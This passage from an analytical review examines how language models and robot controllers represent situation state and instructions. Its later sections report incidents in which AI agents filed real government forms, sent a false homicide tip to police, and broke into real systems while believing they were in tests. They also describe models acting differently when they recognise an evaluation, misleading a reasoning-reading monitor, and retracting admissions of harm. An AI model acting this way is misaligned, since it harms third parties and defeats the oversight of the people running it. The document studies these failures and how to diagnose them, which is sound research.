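The easiest test is to check whether models that score higher on situation tracking also score higher on instruction following. But larger and better-trained models do better at nearly everything, so the two scores would rise together even if neither ability depended on the other. A fair comparison holds general ability constant, for example by comparing models that do equally well on unrelated tests, or by comparing one model's successes with its failures.

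Interventions test the causal claim more directly. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) distinguishes methods that remove information from a network from methods that alter it. Either kind of edit has to be selective. If an edit to the model's representation of the tin also scrambled the identity of the neighbour, we would learn little about the tin's role.

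Negative results are hard to interpret. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) points out that a transformer can build and use a model of the world across several layers, so one layer may be enough to read it but not to control it. Positive results may not generalise. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports an edit that pushed a model towards "yes" in simple contexts. For one set of questions, though, the edit had opposite effects with an empty context and after a full conversation.

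The remaining design trains a model to track the state of a situation, then measures whether its instruction following improves. If it does, state tracking may support instruction following. Any extra training might help, though, so a control group needs the same amount of training with incorrect states.

### Correct outputs with incorrect states

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LogicIF*, provide the most useful scores because they checked both the result and some of the steps. They used a language model to turn 426 programs into plain-language instructions averaging 662 words. The models under test had to carry out each instruction on given inputs without writing code, then report the final output and the values of one to three state trackers, such as how many times they had removed an item from a list. Instructions had about seven test cases on average, and a model got credit for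 its outputs or its states only if they were right in every case.

The table covers the 139 hardest instructions. Its last two columns, calculated from the published percentages, compare each model with itself.

| Model | Outputs right | Outputs and states right | Right outputs that came with a wrong state | Outputs right when states were right | Outputs right when a state was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
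| GPT-5 | 88.49% | 74.10% | 16% | 90% | 80% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, thinking | 73.38% | 51.08% | 30% | 88% | 53% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 71.22% | 41.73% | 41% | 84% | 59% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, not thinking | 44.60% | 24.46% | 45% | 81% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 12.95% | 5.04% | 61% | 50% | 9% |

GPT-4.1-mini produced correct outputs for 99 instructions, but for 41 of them at least one tracked value was wrong in at least one test case. The same was true for 20 of the 123 instructions for which GPT-5 produced correct outputs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models may reach correct answers without strictly following the steps, or by a different route.

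This doesn't necessarily show that the state is unnecessary, because a state tracker is often a side count that doesn't affect the output. In one example, the model must fill six slots by repeatedly taking the longest empty stretch from a list and numbering its middle slot. It must also record the largest number of stretches left on the list immediately after a removal. The model filled the slots correctly but reported a maximum of three instead of two, because it also counted the list after adding to it. It got the stretches right, and those determine how the slots are numbered.

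In another example, the model skipped a look-up that would have returned the value it already had. This was arguably a sensible shortcut, but it left the model's count of look-ups one too low. A third model miscounted how deeply a procedure had called itself, which also had no effect on the result. In all three printed errors with a correct output, the model was right about the part of the state that the output depended on. So the 41% is a poor estimate of how often GPT-4.1-mini succeeded without the state it needed.

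In a fourth printed error, the model recorded the state correctly but took the wrong action. It had to combine the items in a list, working down from item 7 to item 0. It correctly recorded that it had reached item 0, but stopped before processing it and reported 21 instead of 24. The error may be partly due to the instruction's wording, which first gave the stopping condition as "until x becomes zero" and only afterwards explained that the check comes after the item has been processed.

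The last two columns of the table are better evidence of a connection. Every model got more outputs right when its states were right, and differences in general ability between models can't explain this because each comparison involves a single model. But even the hardest instructions vary in difficulty, which could explain the result. For example, a long series of nested conditions makes mistakes more likely in both the counts and the output. GPT-5's difference is also small, and it got a state wrong on only 25 instructions.

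Over all 426 instructions, thinking before answering raised Claude 4 Sonnet's score for outputs from 62.91% to 87.32% and its score for states from 50.94% to 74.65%. The share of instructions with both right rose from 43.90% to 69.72% for Claude 4 Sonnet and from 8.92% to 30.52% for the open model Qwen3-32B. Because thinking improved states and outputs together, we can't tell from these scores whether the better states produced the better outputs. The models were also supposed to carry out the steps in text with or without thinking, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of writing the steps out.

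### Rewarding correct states

Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 27,324 such instructions. It received a reward of 1 if both the output and the state trackers were correct, and 0 otherwise. After 500 training steps, the share of instructions on which it got both right had risen by 16.7 percentage points on a smaller version of the test.

They attribute the improvement partly to the reward for states, which they think kept the model from taking shortcuts. But they report no run that rewarded only the output, so the effect of the state reward is unknown. The state trackers also counted toward the test score, so the model could have gained points by reporting them better. The model improved even more on a set of logic puzzles, by 31.4 points, and it gained 3.1 to 4.6 points on tests of mathematics, programming and science. The training evidently improved its reasoning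 more broadly, so it is harder to attribute the gain in instruction following to better tracking.

Research on agents has come closer to the right control. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) studies agents trained to predict what they will observe next. If these agents act better because they predict better, training them on observations that don't match the situation should spoil the benefit. The study compares training on correct and mismatched observations, includes a control with random rewards, and measures both prediction and task success. It concludes from three benchmarks that better prediction alone can't explain the gains.

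*Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) reports a result that seems to conflict with this one. When the researchers masked the observations and predictions in the agent's training examples, the later gains disappeared and performance got worse. But masking stops the agent from learning from those parts of the text at all, so it removes the practice along with the correct content. Mismatched observations are the better control because they keep the amount and form of the practice the same. The two results suggest that practising predictions helps agents, and that only part of the benefit, if any, comes from the predictions being right.

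### Finding the instruction in the activations

To follow a rule that depends on the situation, a model has to represent both the rule and the situation. Researchers have studied how models represent the rule more than how they connect it to the situation. In 2024, Heo and colleagues found a direction in model activations, which they called an "instruction-following dimension", that predicts whether a model will comply with an instruction.

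Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, doubt that a single mechanism serves every instruction. They trained probes on three models with up to eight billion parameters to distinguish responses that obeyed a constraint from responses that broke it. The nine constraints included word counts, valid JSON (a data format) and a formal tone. A probe trained on one constraint often did badly on another. Removing the information used by a general probe, trained across constraints, had little effect on most of the specialised probes. The general probe was only slightly less accurate than the specialised ones, averaging 0.72 in Llama compared with 0.76, so the difference in accuracy is weaker evidence against a shared mechanism.

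The probes were near chance before the response began and reached about 0.85 to 0.95 during it. Rocchetti and Ferrara conclude that models monitor their compliance as they write but don't plan it in advance. The near-chance result may instead come from the set-up, which pairs prompts with prepared responses, some correct and some not. If the model didn't write those responses, its activations before the first word can't contain information about which one follows. The result is therefore not a strong objection to Heo and colleagues.

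High probe accuracy can also come largely from surface features of the prompt. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports a probe score of 0.97 for detecting which instruction a model follows, but surface features accounted for 0.80 of that.

Interventions show that models use what they represent about an instruction. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, gave a model many requests with and without a constraint such as "use only lowercase letters". They averaged the difference in activations at the last token of the input, which gives one vector for the constraint:

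v = (1/N) Σ_i (x_i⁺ − x_i)

Here x_i⁺ is the list of activations for request i with the constraint, and x_i is the list without it. The researchers then added a scaled copy of v to the activations for new requests that didn't mention the constraint. Compliance with format constraints rose from about 10%, which was accidental, to about 30%. When the prompt also included the constraint, adding the vector improved compliance in two of the four models.

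Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, studied when this representation forms. Their prompts gave an instruction, such as "Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly", and then named an animal. They saved the model's activations at the instruction's last token. Then they ran the model again with a single filler token in place of the instruction, and copied the saved activations into that token. This often made the model rank the right answer higher among its predictions. The saved activations can't contain anything about the animal, because the model computes them before it reaches that word. The activations therefore represent the rule separately from the case it applies to, which would fit the formula a = f(r, s).

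Copying activations from two layers together usually had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of copying each alone. A test that edits one layer at a time could therefore miss information that the model uses, and this may also apply to tests on the represented state.

These experiments show that a model's representation of an instruction can cause it to comply. None of them changes a described situation, so they don't test what happens when compliance also depends on a fact about the situation, such as whether the tin is empty.

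### When a learned habit beats the instruction

Robot models are a clearer example of representation without instruction following. World action models are robot controllers, often built on video generators, that learn to jointly predict how a scene will change and how the robot should move. Many repeat the task they were trained on in a scene even when instructed to do a different one. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) investigates why.

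Researchers compared a model that often ignored instructions with a version they had trained to follow them. The extra training used demonstrations in which the same scene required different movements depending on the instruction. For one model, OpenWAM, this raised success on new scenes from 11.05% to 47.76%. The researchers then tested whether linear probes could identify which parts of the image belonged to the object named in the instruction.

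Averaged over all the layers and positions tested, the probes were right 77.5% of the time in the instruction-following version and 51.5% in the other. Chance is 50%, so the second average is weak evidence for Ji and colleagues' claim that both versions encode the target, although single layers may have done better. Their interventions are stronger evidence for the claim.

Suppose a robot has always picked up object B in a certain scene, and the instruction now names object A. Ji and colleagues propose that the activations for A's part of the image contain a signal from the instruction, while those for B's part contain a signal from past training. The signals compete, and the robot reaches for the winner. To isolate the instruction's signal, they ran the model on the same image with an instruction naming A and then with one naming B:

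I = ½ [(a_A − b_A) − (a_B − b_B)]

Here a and b are the activations for the two objects, and the subscript is the object the instruction names. Whatever the instruction doesn't affect, such as the objects' appearance, cancels out. Adding 32 times this signal to object A raised OpenWAM's success on a set of picking tasks from 3.8% to 53.0%, with no further training. Shifting the signal associated with past training from object B to object A raised success to 50.8%.

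The first result is good evidence that the signal can direct the robot. But the researchers chose which part of the image to strengthen, so they also supplied the location of the right object. The second result is more ambiguous because they could not separate the effect of past training from the visual difference between the objects. The edit may partly have made A resemble B in the activations, though averaging over many scenes should have reduced this problem.

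Ji and colleagues then trained the models to make the instructed object easier to read from their activations. They added small linear classifiers at three layers and trained them to mark the parts of the image that the object occupied. The classifiers' errors also updated the main model's weights. The new examples paired familiar images with different instructions but contained no movements. They discarded the classifiers after training.

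| OpenWAM on 50 tasks with changed goals | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Completes the instructed task | 5.1% | 65.1% |
| Completes the task it practised in that scene | 80.9% | 11.4% |
| Reaches the instructed object | 14.4% | 90.3% |

At one layer, the strength of the instruction's signal rose from 3.4 to 14.1 while its direction stayed nearly the same. The component associated with past training fell only from 26.1 to 22.9, so it remained larger. The larger signal therefore doesn't always determine the model's behavior. The comparison doesn't rule out competition between the two signals, though, because the past-training component also includes the objects' appearance.

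The gains varied across scenes, models and tasks. In scenes that had no labels in training, OpenWAM completed the instructed task 49.6% of the time and the practised one 32.0%. A second model, LingBot-VA, improved only from 12.3% to 29.8% on the tasks with changed goals. In tests of placing objects, it reached the right destination slightly more often but succeeded slightly less often, because the training had made it worse at grasping.

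This experiment comes closest to showing that training a representation improves instruction following. The robots practised marking an object and became much better at moving to it. Training with the wrong object marked would show how much of the gain came from correct labels and how much from practice with unfamiliar instructions. The object was also visible, so the models had to connect a phrase with something in an image, whereas a helper who has only read about the cellar key has to infer its location from a series of events.

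### Changing what a language model acts on

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar gap in a language model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b moved through a small grid drawn in text, where it had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. It saw the whole grid at every step, so it didn't have to remember anything.

Before the model began to reason, probes decoded from its activations whether it had the key and whether the door was open, with 100% accuracy on states they had not been trained on. They identified its exact location only 34.8% of the time, but were within one square 95.5% of the time. The model still made bad moves. In three printed cases, it correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into the wall.

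Okcu and colleagues also asked the model about its surroundings at different points in its reasoning. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one of its six answers changed from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, in only 14 of those cases. In 66 of the 161 changes from a good move to a bad one, all six answers stayed correct. Errors about the situation, at least those the model could report, don't explain most of the changes in its preferred move.

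They also calculated how much value the model lost by not choosing the best move for the state read from its activations. This loss fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 afterwards. The calculation relies on an estimate of how much the model valued each square, which predicted only 29.2% of its moves before reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. The 0.467 figure may therefore reflect a poor estimate as much as a mismatch between the represented state and the chosen move.

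A sentence stating that the model's second-choice move was correct changed its preferred move in 62.5% to 100% of cases, depending on how strongly it already favoured its first choice. A neutral sentence changed it in 9.6% of cases. Adding a direction associated with a particular move to the model's activations produced that move only 3.6% of the time, no more often than adding a random direction did.

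Neither intervention changed the state the model represents, so neither shows whether the model's action depends on that state. The added sentence recommended a move without describing anything in the grid. The activation edits were meant to change the move, not the represented location of the agent or the key, and the researchers chose where to make them based on how firmly the model had settled on a move.

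Another of their experiments comes closer to testing this. They gave the model the grid from one decision and the beginning of its reasoning from another. The model then gave a probability of about 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that matched the borrowed reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move that matched the grid in the prompt. This held even when they borrowed only the first tenth of the reasoning. So the model often followed the borrowed reasoning rather than the situation in the prompt. That reasoning may have contained both a description of the other grid and ideas about where to go, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

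### How well the evidence supports each claim

The evidence is strongest against the claim that a correct state is sufficient for following instructions. The model that walked into walls could report them, and Qwen3-VL could describe a robot's table but couldn't guide the robot once objects had changed places. A defender of the claim could say that the information was present but not in a form the model could use to act. Ji and colleagues' results fit that defence, since strengthening a weak signal was enough to change what the robot did. But the defence makes the claim almost impossible to refute, because any failure could then be blamed on the form of the information.

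It remains unclear whether reliable instruction following requires a represented state. The correct outputs with wrong counts in LogicIF don't rule this out, and the experiments with people show only that people can manage without a mental model when they have enough feedback or ready-made steps.

The causal claim has the best support, but only for simpler tasks. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped the labels connecting people with countries, the model's answers about where the people lived changed as predicted. Answering a question is a limited kind of instruction following, because the model only has to report the state. To follow "Throw away the tin if it is empty", the model has to apply a rule to the state without reporting it. Nobody has published the equivalent experiment for such requests in language models.

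### The missing experiment

The experiment could use short stories that end in different states, each followed by an instruction whose correct action depends on that state. In one story Omar fills a tin with biscuits, and in a matching one he fills it and then takes them out again. The researchers would copy activations from the empty-tin run into the full-tin run, where the model has to choose between throwing the tin away and putting it on the shelf.

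If the experiment used only one rule and the model now threw the tin away, the copied activations might have carried either the fact "empty" or just the decision "throw away". This ambiguity is a serious problem because language models often seem to work out a state only when it is needed, and by then the activations may already contain the decision. A second, reversed rule separates the two possibilities. In the table, the copied activations always come from a run with the ordinary rule.

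| | Empty tins go in the bin, full ones on the shelf | Empty tins go on the shelf, full ones in the bin |
|---|---|---|
| Correct action for the full tin, before the edit | Shelf | Bin |
| After the edit, if it carries the state "empty" | Bin | Shelf |
| After the edit, if it carries the decision "throw away" | Bin | Bin |

Only the reversed rule gives different predictions for the state and the decision. A model that put the tin on the shelf under the reversed rule would be applying that rule to a state the text doesn't describe.

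The study would also need several controls:

1. Copy activations from a story in which the tin is also full but the wording differs. The action shouldn't change.
2. Ask about the key and the neighbour after the edit. Those answers should stay the same.
3. Add an instruction that doesn't depend on the tin, such as replying in French. The model should still obey it.
4. Edit several layers together as well as one at a time.
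5. Repeat the test with objects, rules and settings that the researchers didn't use to find the activations.

Erasing the tin's state instead of replacing it would test whether the model needs that state to follow both rules. If it does, the model should do no better than chance on them after the erasure but still reply in French.

A training study could use the same stories. One group of models would train on reporting each story's final state, without any instructions to act. A second group would train for the same amount of time on the same stories, but with each story paired with the report from a different one. If only the first group got better at deciding what to do with the tin, and neither got better at keeping to a word limit, the improvement would have come from tracking the situation correctly.

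## Judging why an agent departed from its instructions

An agent that does the wrong thing may have misjudged the situation, misread the instruction, or understood both and acted wrongly anyway. Suppose Nadia tells a household robot to throw away the blue tin if it is empty, and the robot throws it away with the biscuits inside. The robot may have represented the tin as empty. It may have known about the biscuits but taken "empty" to mean that the tin no longer held the key. Or it may have known the tin held biscuits, understood the request, and thrown the tin away regardless.

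| Explanation | Evidence for it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong picture | The agent describes the situation wrongly before it acts, and correcting the fact changes the action | Better information, or a check of the facts before acting |
| Misread scope | It describes the situation correctly, and clarifying what the instruction covers changes the action | A clearer instruction, or a rule to ask when in doubt |
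| Acting anyway | It states both the facts and the limits correctly, and neither correction changes the action | Different training, or a barrier the agent doesn't control |

An agent that breaks an instruction it knows isn't necessarily being defiant. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses the term "agentic misalignment" for cases in which a model pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model. But people who show goal neglect break a rule they know without any such motive, and an agent absorbed in a task might do the same.

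### Forms, fees and a false tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts incidents from testing and internal use into four categories. Claude models ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

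The incidents with gated data and the fetching tool are workarounds by definition. An agent that looks for another route to data behind a fee must have represented the fee at least as an obstacle, so it was hardly unaware of the restriction. But it may have treated the fee like a broken link rather than a sign that it lacked permission, which would be misread scope. We would need evidence that the agent knew it wasn't allowed to have the data to classify the incident as acting anyway.

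An agent can more easily mistake a real site for part of a test when it is filling in forms. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department after practice environments had failed to load. The agents may have mistaken the real site for the practice one. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) describes what appears to be the same case, and says the model submitted the forms "instead of stopping before submission". If its instructions told it to stop there, mistaking the site can't fully explain the submissions, because the instruction would have applied on a practice site too.

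The best-documented case is a tip sent to the Philadelphia police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of it. Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions ruled out purchases, logins, new accounts, personal data and destructive submissions, but not submitting forms. In July 2026 it landed on a page with a police tip form for an unsolved homicide. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. The police site flagged the tip as spam, and it did not reach investigators.

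The sentence about the description would suit almost any tip form, so the model seems to have followed the stereotype of a tip instead of the facts on this page. That doesn't show what the model thought the form was, because it would have had to invent a sighting whether it expected a detective or nobody to read the tip.

A wrong picture is plausible, because a request for "example tasks" can lead a model to treat the page as practice material. Misread scope is plausible too. The model may have known that the police would receive the tip and still concluded that sending it was allowed, since the list of forbidden actions didn't include forms and a short message doesn't look destructive. To see that it is destructive, the model would have to infer what a false lead does to an investigation. To classify this as acting anyway, we would need a sign that the model had made that inference before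 sending the tip, and the tip itself contains none.

The gap in the instructions is the only contributing cause we can be sure of. Closing it might well have prevented the tip, but we still wouldn't know what the model believed. Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had confirmed that its monitoring worked. That measure, too, might well have prevented the tip without showing what the model believed.

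### Three break-ins with different explanations

Anthropic investigated more serious cases in much greater depth in an assessment published in September 2026. It covered four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems the exercise covered. For three of the incidents, researchers edited the record of what the model had seen, reran the model from that point and checked whether it still went ahead.

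| Model | How it described its target | Effect of the edits |
|---|---|---|
| Internal research model | Part of a replica of the internet | It backed off in 5.5% of reruns after seeing a real company's name, in none when the name was fictitious, and in all when its reasoning began with a statement that the target was real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | It acted on the company's site in 69% of unedited reruns, 67% with added proof that the company was real, 23% with a notice forbidding access, and none with a stronger note from the operator |
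| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulation | Signs of a real system raised the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% either way |

Opus 4.7 is the clearest example of misread scope. It already treated the company as real, so more proof of that made little difference, but a notice about permission did change its behavior. The percentages are consistent with 48 reruns per version, which would mean the proof changed the outcome of one run and the notice changed 22.

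The research model misunderstood its situation but was partly responsible for the error. While working out whether the internet was real, it classed 31% of its observations as signs of a real system. A separate copy of the model, shown the same observations one at a time, classed 66% of them that way.

Mythos 5 comes closest to acting anyway, since it often continued after acknowledging that the target might be real. But when its input included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet, it never continued by the original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated alternative. So its picture of the situation still affected what it did. It seems to have treated any remaining doubt as permission to continue, which Anthropic describes as a combination of biased reasoning and recklessness.

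In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents to the models having a wrong picture of their situation, because they kept writing that they were in a simulation. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. An agent's account of its actions is useful evidence, but choosing between the three explanations also requires testing what changes the agent's behaviour.

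Such a test also works for milder failures. Suppose an agent doesn't report that a file it needed was missing, but does report it when its instructions include a general request to report obstacles. The request contains no information about the file, so the agent had probably already detected that it was missing but hadn't treated reporting it as part of the job. The request might instead have made the agent check more carefully. Asking the agent about the file in a run without the request would help distinguish these explanations.

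### The belief that it is only a test

A tip form might lead to a detective or to a test script. Which one it leads to is a fact about the situation, like the location of the cellar key, and it determines who is involved, what the action will cause and why someone gave the instruction. Web pages rarely include this information, and a page can contain the same words in both cases, so two agents could have the same textbase but different situation models.

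Anthropic suggests that training may push models to assume they are in a simulation when they are unsure, because many of their training environments are simulations. That assumption may be reasonable as a guess about probability, but an agent also has to consider what happens if it is wrong. At one point Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%, which would mean harming a real system in about one in 20 such actions. When researchers asked why it was proceeding, it lowered the figure to 1–2%. Across similar exchanges, it withdrew its admission of possible harm in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

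This belief can distort an evaluation in either direction. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that later sent the false tip, often wrote that it was being evaluated when Anthropic tested it in scenarios involving blackmail and attempted murder (Anthropic's published assessment, quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic didn't trust these tests to show how Haiku would behave in a real situation, and withheld the full results.

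A model may also behave worse because it thinks nothing is at stake. When Anthropic recreated the cybersecurity incidents in a simulation, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had correctly described at least part of the setting as fake. The risk in real use depends on how often a model mistakes a real setting for a fake one, which a simulation can't measure directly because its setting is fake.

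### Checks an evaluator can run

An evaluator can have the agent pause before any step that is hard to reverse and report which system it is about to affect, who will receive the result and what gives it permission. Anthropic's investigators put such questions to the models at many points in the incident records, and the answers depended on when they asked. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88% of its answers shortly after it had settled on its plan, but in only about 15% by action 250 of 1,881.

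The form of the question also affects the answers. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when the question was described as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. Opus 4.7 claimed to have authorisation in 75% of its answers. When investigators then asked who had granted it and whether it covered a real company's system, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. The follow-up was rather leading, but asking for the source of a belief clearly reveals more than asking a yes-or-no question.

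A copy of the model that hasn't been working on the task can independently assess the working model's observations. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown its observations one at a time, classified 79% of them as coming from real systems. The working model had clearly identified about 1% as coming from real systems, although it often didn't address the question.

Paired scenarios that differ in one fact can test whether the agent's answers are related to its actions. For the police form, one version could add a notice that detectives read every tip, and another could add to the instructions that false statements count as destructive. If only the notice stops the model, it probably misunderstood the situation, whereas if only the added instruction does, it probably misread the scope of its instructions. A third version should add an irrelevant notice of similar length, in case any interruption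 is enough to stop the model. Running each version from the beginning is also better, because Anthropic's reruns started from records in which the model had already misbehaved, and some of the later harm may have just continued that behavior.

A written state is useful only if the evaluator compares it with records that the agent didn't write. In Song and Cai's simulated tasks, this comparison usually revealed an error before the first invalid action. Without the comparison, the written state can mislead its reader. An automated monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning flagged only about 1% of its actions, apparently because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. But discarding the agent's notes isn't always better, because the monitor would probably have missed the research model's break-in if the model hadn't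 written about the harm it had caused.

The last check is to require the agent to stop when a precondition fails, for example when the practice site doesn't load. The research model went looking for other targets after its assigned one had shut down. In reruns, investigators told it that it could end an impossible task without penalty if it gave a valid reason, and it then always gave up within four turns of losing its target. This only helps if the agent is actually able to end the task. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to end an impossible task, but the command failed because of a misconfiguration. The model tried seven more times during the run, and also broke into a third party's machine.

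Telling an agent its limits once may not be enough. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when the latest message restricted it to the systems named in its task, but in only 40% when that message came three turns earlier. The original prompt hadn't specified the scope, so the message may have worked partly by giving the model new information. Missing information doesn't explain the drop to 40%, because the message was still in the model's input. The drop looks more like goal neglect, and it is a good reason to enforce the stop from outside the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one such safeguard. When a model tries to leave its test environment, a classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

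Training can also make stopping more likely. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 on a wider range of tasks meant to teach limits, including impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. This version averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

### When a better situation model doesn't help

Opus 4.7 already knew that the company was real, so a more accurate picture of its website would have changed little. Permission is arguably also a fact about the situation, because it concerns what the company has agreed to. Misreading scope would then partly be a mistake about who has allowed what. Distinguishing it from other mistakes about the situation is still useful in practice, because an agent can't learn what its user meant to authorise by inspecting a website.

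A better situation model helps an agent evade its instructions when its aims conflict with them. Anthropic warns that models may come to recognise evaluations and behave better only during them. To hide a change from a reviewer, an agent has to represent what the reviewer will look at. Suppose a helper knows that Omar moved the key from the tin to the drawer, and that Nadia still believes it is in the tin. He can tell her that Omar moved it, but he can also take the key, knowing that she won't look for it in the drawer.
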